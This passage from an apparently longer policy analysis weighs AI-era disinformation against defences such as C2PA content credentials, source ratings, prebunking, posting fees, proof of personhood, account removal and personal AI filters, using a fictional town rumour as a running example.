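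A small difference of this kind can have a large effect on how far a story spreads. Suppose each share of a true story leads to 0.90 further shares on average, and each share of a false one leads to 0.95. A story that starts with one share ends up with an average of $1/(1-r)$ shares in total, where $r$ is the average number of further shares each share leads to. The true story therefore gets 10 shares and the false one gets 20, even though people are only about 6% more likely to pass on the false one. The same effect could help defenders, because a platform that made people slightly less willing to share the false story would halve its reach without refuting it.

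Juul and Ugander's result therefore corrects the explanation for the attacker's advantage without removing it, but doesn't show that the advantage applies everywhere. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, debunking changed what people were willing to post much more than promotion did. The participants had just heard a careful argument, while Twitter users had often seen only a headline.

### A comparison with cyber security

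Cyber security, unlike information contests, has a direct test with AI on both sides. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 fifteen-minute matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had to protect a computer with security flaws while breaking into the other team's identical one.

In tests by Balassone and colleagues, defending agents succeeded more often than attackers only when a fix counted even if it broke the service it was supposed to protect. By that measure, the defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers broke in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when fixes had to leave everything running, and to 15.2% when it was also required that nobody had broken in. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' success rate. The sample was small, and some of the researchers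 work for the company that makes the software they tested.

Fact-checkers could also define success in different ways. Publishing a correction is like fixing one flaw. It is harder to do this without flagging true posts, and harder still to make sure that nobody believes the falsehood anymore. An AI checker that is right 90% of the time may do well by the first standard and badly by the last, so a claim that defenders are winning is unclear unless it specifies the standard.

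### The campaigns that nobody caught

All evidence about the reach of real campaigns comes from those that were discovered. DC Weekly's operators left the language model's notes in their articles, and the users described in OpenAI's reports wrote their plans on a system that OpenAI monitors. A more careful group could avoid these mistakes by running an open model on its own computers and reading its articles before publishing them.

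Suppose 100 campaigns are under way, 90 clumsy and ten skilled, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only one of the skilled ones. Of the 46 campaigns they catch, 98% are clumsy. Of the 54 that remain undetected, one in six is skilled. Researchers who study only the detected campaigns will conclude that AI propaganda is nearly always incompetent.

However, successful campaigns also attract attention. The yacht story reached Congress, which gave journalists a reason to trace its source. A falsehood that millions of people believe is hard to hide, even if its author is easy to hide. Undetected campaigns are therefore more likely to be small, slow or private than enormous. Examples would include the friendly accounts that share recipes for two years, or a chatbot that argues with one person at a time.

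It is fairly well established that AI lets propagandists produce more without losing quality, and that most of the campaigns caught so far had small audiences. Nobody has measured whether any of them changed what a population believes. Measuring this would require platform data and funding, and researchers in IPIE's 2025 survey said lack of funding had overtaken lack of data as their biggest obstacle.

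## Defences that do not refute claims one by one

Refutation takes a lot of resources, partly because a defender has to do more of it whenever an attacker makes another claim. The resources needed for other defences depend on something else, such as the number of genuine photographs, sources or readers. If one of these defences works well and a majority has the resources to use it, premise 6 is false and the argument fails.

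Three questions help to judge each defence: whether it needs more resources as the number of falsehoods grows, how well it has worked, and whether it protects everyone or only the people who use it. A successful defence could bring the cost ratio $k$ back towards 1, which would restore proportional shares. It could also make the number of falsehoods matter less, so a majority would no longer need to match the attacker's output.

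### Signing genuine content

Provenance is a checkable record of where content came from and whether anyone altered it. A defender who relies on it spends money authenticating genuine material instead of refuting false material. A hospital that publishes 50 documents a year has to sign only those 50, however many forgeries attackers produce.

The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA explains how the system works. Suppose that Eastmere's council photographs its new disinfectant tank:

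1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as when it was taken and on what device.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single pixel.
3. It puts the facts and the hash into a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to forge one.
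4. It attaches the manifest to the photo. An invisible watermark can also link the photo to a stored copy of the manifest, in case somebody removes the attached one.
5. If the council crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software adds the crop to the record and signs it again.
6. A reader's app recalculates the hash, checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and shows the result.

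The check takes a moment and costs almost nothing, so $k$ is far below 1 for an altered photo that still carries its original credentials. An attacker can avoid the check by removing the credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them anyway, and that readers can infer nothing from their absence.

A valid signature also doesn't make a picture true. If the council had photographed an empty drum with the right label, the credentials would still be valid. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), checking the signature can show that the signed statements haven't changed, but not that the scene is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that how far people should trust the content depends on how far they trust the signer.

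Apple's Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro that went on sale in September 2026, shows how narrow the guarantee is even in a very well-engineered system. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes a camera sensor that signs the raw pixels before they leave the hardware. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. This proves what light reached the sensor, but InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers pointed out the light might have come from a screen showing a fake. Apple runs a separate fraud analysis, but Gregory found that Apple's technical paper doesn't say whether it looks for photographed screens.

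Provenance is even less useful against the Eastmere rumour, which is 18 words of text. Young and colleagues say that signed metadata works only for text in certain formats, such as PDF files. AI companies can watermark text by slightly favouring some words over others, which leaves a statistical pattern. Anthropic has started doing this with new Claude models, but the European code of practice exempts passages under 200 tokens (word fragments) because they are too short to mark reliably (Tom's Hardware, *Claude will begin digitally watermarking marking AI-generated text and images*). The rumour is short enough to be exempt, and it would have no watermark if a person wrote it.

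The hospital would benefit more from publishing signed admission figures before anyone asked for them. Monthly reports would let any parent or chatbot check whether asthma admissions had doubled, and the hospital could use them to answer every later rumour about the same numbers. But it can't publish figures in advance on every subject an attacker might think of, and parents who distrust the hospital won't be reassured by its signature.

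### How far provenance has spread

Provenance tools for photographers are now easy to find. In May 2026 Canon launched a newsroom system that Reuters had helped test (Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*). Apple's tool is optional and unavailable in China, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU can't take signed photos, according to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026).

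Readers see much less of this than photographers do. When the Washington Post uploaded a video with credentials to several platforms, none of them kept the credentials, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Platforms also use provenance data to label AI content. When Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms in October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169. In Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. TikTok says it has labelled more than three billion items in total (C2PA (2026)), but that figure doesn't show how many it missed.

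Laws may close some of these gaps. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required companies to mark AI output so that machines can detect it. A bill from the California Legislature requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data from January 2027. However, a label on AI content works only if the attacker uses a tool that adds one. The rules also have odd results. Stan (2026) observes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark marks text the model only proofread, while a publisher can release a wholly AI-written article without a label. The EU allows this if a person has reviewed the article and someone takes editorial responsibility for it (National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*).

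The credentials themselves have flaws. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that C2PA's specifications fail to meet their own security goals. One photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but months later one checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. The researchers also changed the location recorded in a Google Pixel photo without invalidating its signature. A signed photo from Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had altered the file. Golaszewski and colleagues call the system promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

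Attackers can also use the labels to discredit genuine content, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone might use an AI tool to remove one leaf from a real photo of police violence so that platforms label the photo as AI-edited. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of an image was edited.

Wider adoption would make credentials more useful, but it would also make life harder for people without them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 photos are genuine, 100 are fabricated, and only genuine photos have credentials. If half of the genuine photos have credentials, 18% of the photos without them are fabricated. If 90% of the genuine photos have credentials, that share rises to 53%, and a reader has good reason to distrust any photo without them. The 90 genuine photos without credentials may come from people with old phones, or from people who removed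 the record for their own safety. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to leak footage anonymously, but her editing software has prompted her for her name and email address, and the provenance data might identify her. Apple reduces this risk by putting the same signature on every Reference Image.

### A proposed measure of the work saved

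Luberisse (2025), in *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare*, proposed a measure of how much work provenance tools save. The Verification Cost Asymmetry (VCA) coefficient compares two populations that face the same claims:

$$\text{VCA} = \frac{\text{expected verification cost for the adversary population}}{\text{expected verification cost for the home population}}.$$

Effort is measured as the number of steps a person takes plus a weighted amount of computer time. The home population receives signed bundles that link each claim to its sources, and its members check a few randomly chosen links. The adversary population lacks these tools and must compare sources by hand.

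Luberisse reports that in a laboratory study of 240 people, those with bundles took 4.2 seconds on average instead of 15.7, and 1.8 actions instead of 12.3, without losing accuracy. Luberisse also reports ratios from 15:1 to 47:1 in a field study and 25:1 in a case study.

These figures are tentative. They come from a single-author preprint that describes each of its studies in a few sentences. The laboratory averages give ratios of only about 4:1 in time and 7:1 in actions. Luberisse calls the field results preliminary, gives no sample size, and partly simulated the adversary's costs. He calculated the "measured" 25:1 ratio by listing the steps each population would need for a fictional government report and dividing 75 by 3.

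A high VCA coefficient isn't necessarily good either, because it would double if checking became twice as hard for people without the tools and no easier for anyone else. It also leaves out the effort of making a falsehood, so it can't replace $k$. Luberisse says that the bundles verify provenance, not truth, so a signed falsehood would pass as quickly as a signed fact.

### Judging sources instead of claims

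A defender can also check a sample of what a source publishes and discount the rest if the sample contains too many falsehoods. At ten dollars a check, a sample of 20 posts costs 200 dollars, whether the source publishes 1,000 or 100,000.

Suppose the rule is to distrust any source with at least two false statements in a sample of 20. A source that lies half the time will almost certainly fail. One that is wrong 10% of the time fails in 61% of samples, and a careful one that is wrong 2% of the time fails in 6%. Distrusting a source after a single false statement would catch more bad sources but would also reject a third of the careful ones. The checker also has to distinguish lies from jokes and exaggeration, since a source that calls a budget "the worst in history" may not mean it literally.

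Random sampling fails against an attacker who hides a few lies among many accurate statements. The Russian site DC Weekly hid little more than a dozen invented stories among its 22,889 articles. If everything else had been accurate, a random sample of 20 articles would have had only about a 1% chance of including one of those stories. Checkers would do better to look up the site's journalists, who did not exist, or to choose the claims that matter most.

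Source ratings can be accurate. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had nearly 2,000 Americans rate 60 news sites. When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings were weighted equally, the results closely matched the ratings of professional fact-checkers. But accurate ratings may not change what people believe. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to use a browser extension that showed credibility ratings beside links. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much unreliable news people read, though the heaviest readers of it may have read less. A platform could protect more people by using the ratings to decide what everyone sees.

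This defence puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In Pennycook and Rand's experiments, the crowd did much worse without the ratings of people who had never heard of the site they were rating. Much of the crowd's accuracy therefore came from distrusting unfamiliar sites, which would count against an honest new local paper as much as a fake one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that this is hard to avoid, because a cheat who can easily take a new name can drop a bad reputation and start again, so people have to treat every newcomer with some suspicion. A nurse in Eastmere who opened an account to report a real problem with the water would have no track record.

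AI models are easier to judge this way, because there are few of them and each answers millions of questions. Forethought suggests that independent evaluators publish the share of each model's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and check whether the model's answers to different audiences contradict each other. Evaluators would not be able to test a model that an attacker runs in private.

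### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means teaching people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it in the 1960s to vaccination with a weakened virus. For instance, a short video might explain scapegoating and show a harmless example. The cost of prebunking with videos depends on how many people watch them and how often they need reminding, not on the number of falsehoods.

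Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this on YouTube in 2022. They showed short videos as advertisements and, within a day, asked some viewers to identify the technique used in a headline. Viewers answered correctly about five percentage points more often than other users, and each view cost about five cents. Reaching all 10,000 adults in Eastmere would cost about 500 dollars. If the result held there, about 500 more of them would recognise the technique, at about a dollar each.

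The effect fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit of a prebunking game lasted at least three months when they kept testing the players, but was no longer significant after two months when they didn't. Repeating the campaign every two months would cost Eastmere 3,000 dollars a year, which is still cheap.

What people learn is less certain. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of prebunking games and found that players became more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true from false. That would help an attacker who wants people to doubt everything. The five-point gain on YouTube was in recognising a technique, not in judging a claim. The Eastmere post names no scapegoat and reads like an ordinary statistic, so a viewer might apply every lesson correctly and still believe it.

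In the contest formula, prebunking would act like a small truth advantage. Even if it made false claims 5% less persuasive, a cost ratio of ten would fall only to 9.5. People who haven't watched the prebunking videos may also benefit slightly, if those who have pass on fewer falsehoods.

### Making senders pay

Charges directly reduce the cost ratio by making falsehoods more expensive to publish. If publishing one of the AI articles in *VEX-Bench* had cost an extra ten cents, $k$ would have fallen from about 12 to about 1.6. The idea dates from 1992, when the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making computers do a small calculation before sending each email, which would take little computing for one message but a great deal for a million.

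Honest people would also have to pay a fee of ten cents per post. Someone who posted five times a day would owe about 180 dollars a year, which might silence a poor resident but not a well-funded attacker. One of the political campaigns whose plans OpenAI found had a budget of up to 600,000 dollars a year, enough for six million posts.

A refundable deposit puts more of the cost on liars. Suppose each post requires a one-dollar deposit, which the sender loses if a checker finds the post false. If checkers catch 10% of false posts and wrongly punish 1% of honest ones, a false post costs its author ten cents on average, and an honest post costs one cent. But someone has to check the posts, and whoever decides which deposits to keep has a new kind of power over speech.

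Rate limits slow the spread of messages without anyone having to judge whether they are true. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and said that the spread of such messages fell by 70%. The limit slows true messages just as much, including urgent warnings. An earlier simulation of WhatsApp's forwarding limits, by Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019), found that the limits delayed popular content considerably but often didn't stop it.

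Proof of personhood limits each person to one account, or a few. Steven Adler and colleagues (2024) described credentials that would let people show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An attacker with 1% of the population would then have about 1% of the accounts, no matter how many an AI could run. This comes closest to restoring the proportional-share argument, though the shares would depend on the number of people rather than on money. Reach would still be unequal, because some accounts have hundreds of followers and others have hundreds of thousands.

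An attacker could also rent credentials. Renting them for 1,000 accounts at 20 dollars each would cost 20,000 dollars, which would deter a prankster but not a government. The issuer must confirm that each applicant is a distinct person, for example by checking identity papers or scanning their eyes. People without papers might lose their right to speak online, and a careless or dishonest issuer could reveal who anonymous critics are.

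These charges protect everyone on a platform, including people who have never heard of them. Honest speakers bear most of the inconvenience, so the total burden grows with the amount of honest speech.

### Removal and legal limits

Removing attackers' accounts is one way to stop an attacking minority instead of copying it, as Christiano suggested. The effort required depends on the number of attackers, and removal protects everyone at once.

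There is some evidence that removing accounts reduces misinformation. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that less misinformation then circulated, even among users who had followed the removed accounts and stayed on the platform. They couldn't determine how much of the fall the removals caused, because so much else happened that month. Removal works less well when attackers can rebuild with little effort, as DC Weekly's operators apparently did within months of being exposed.

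Whoever decides what is false can use that power for other purposes. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets any government minister order a correction or a removal, and several of the first orders went to opposition politicians and parties. Forethought argues that a law against blatant falsehoods by AI systems might do good if courts applied it reasonably and set a high bar for "blatant", but that it could also become a tool for pushing a political agenda.

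If Eastmere's council could remove posts about the water, it could remove the asthma rumour in a minute. It could remove a true warning just as easily, and residents couldn't tell the two cases apart because they would see neither post. A mistaken refutation does less harm because people can still read the original claim and compare the two.

Some rules can be enforced without deciding what is true. A platform can ban networks of accounts that pretend to be unconnected people, even if everything they post is accurate. Such a rule would cover the Chinese government's 50c posts, which contain little to refute. Forethought suggests rules against companies paying AI developers for favourable treatment by the developers' models, and against models producing contradictory claims for different audiences. These rules are narrower than a ban on falsehoods, because they wouldn't stop one person from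 lying on a single account.

### Personal AI filters

A personal filter is an AI system that reads whatever its user would see and hides or flags what seems false. Unlike a trustworthy information environment, it is excludable, because the seller can refuse to protect anyone who doesn't pay. This solves the free-riding problem.

The cost of a filter depends on how much its user reads. At the *VEX-Bench* price of about 18 cents a check, checking 20 articles a day would cost about 1,300 dollars a year. At the one cent per claim that *ClaimCheck* reports, checking one claim in each article would cost 73 dollars. Users could save most of this by sharing results, as they can with published refutations, but a company that sells filters has a reason to keep its results from people who haven't bought one. Judging by existing AI checkers, filters would probably work well on old claims and badly on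 new, local ones. Nobody has tested how years of using one would affect a town's beliefs.

Filters can protect people who don't use them. In the earlier example, each share of a false story led to 0.95 further shares, for an average total of 20. If 30% of people used filters and never passed the story on, each share would lead to 0.665 further shares, and the total would fall to about three. This assumes filter users are scattered evenly among everyone else. If they mostly talk to one another, the story spreads among the other 70% as before.

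Clustering seems likely, because friends often have similar incomes and tastes. Suppose 30% of Eastmere buys filters, and 2% of the buyers believe the rumour, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 29% of the town still believes it, and the buyers have to live with whatever the town votes to do about its water. They also have less reason to pay for a local newspaper or volunteer as checkers, so the shared information environment may get worse even as the filters improve what they see.

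Different filters may also rely on different sources. If one company's filter relies on the hospital and another's on a parents' campaign, two neighbours could each get consistent, well-sourced and incompatible accounts of the water. Neither would see the other's evidence, so neither could correct the other. A company that controlled a popular filter could shape its users' beliefs without their noticing, which would give an attacker a reason to buy the company. Forethought argues for giving governments, opposition parties and AI companies access to powerful AI advice at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Open standards for showing what a filter has hidden, and why, would also help people check the filters.

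### Which defences need agreement

The table shows how each defence relates to the proportional-share argument. "Bypasses" means a group can protect its beliefs without matching the attacker's output.

| Defence | Cost grows with | Effect on shares | Can one group do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Genuine items published | Bypasses, mainly for images and records | Yes for signing; others must preserve and check the credentials |
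| Judging sources | Number of sources, including new names | Bypasses, if new names are hard to get | Yes |
| Prebunking | Viewers and reminders | Bypasses slightly | Yes |
| Fees and deposits | Honest posts | Restores, by raising the attacker's costs | No |
| Proof of personhood | Number of people | Restores, by headcount | No |
| Removal | Number of attackers | Bypasses | Only if it controls the platform or the law |
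| Personal filters | What users read | Bypasses for buyers | Yes |

A single group can adopt some of these defences on its own, just as Taylor's sub-coalitions could each act independently. These defences have the weakest evidence of changing what a whole population believes. Fees and personhood checks would change more, but the only platform to adopt them would lose users. If one of Eastmere's two forums charged ten cents a post and the other was free, the attacker and many honest residents would move to the free one.

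Even provenance labelling depends on cooperation between companies. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in Indicator's March audit. But Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because the companies hadn't all adopted the same signals. In August 2026 Indicator could find publicly available detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies, and it fooled all but one of those detectors.

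These defences rely on majority agreement, which a small minority usually can't produce, so they give the larger side an advantage that the attacker can't copy. They also create new positions of power, because someone has to keep the list of trusted signers, issue the personhood credentials or order the removals. An attacker who gained control of the list could remove Eastmere's hospital with a single decision, and every admission figure the hospital had signed would then appear to come from an untrusted source.
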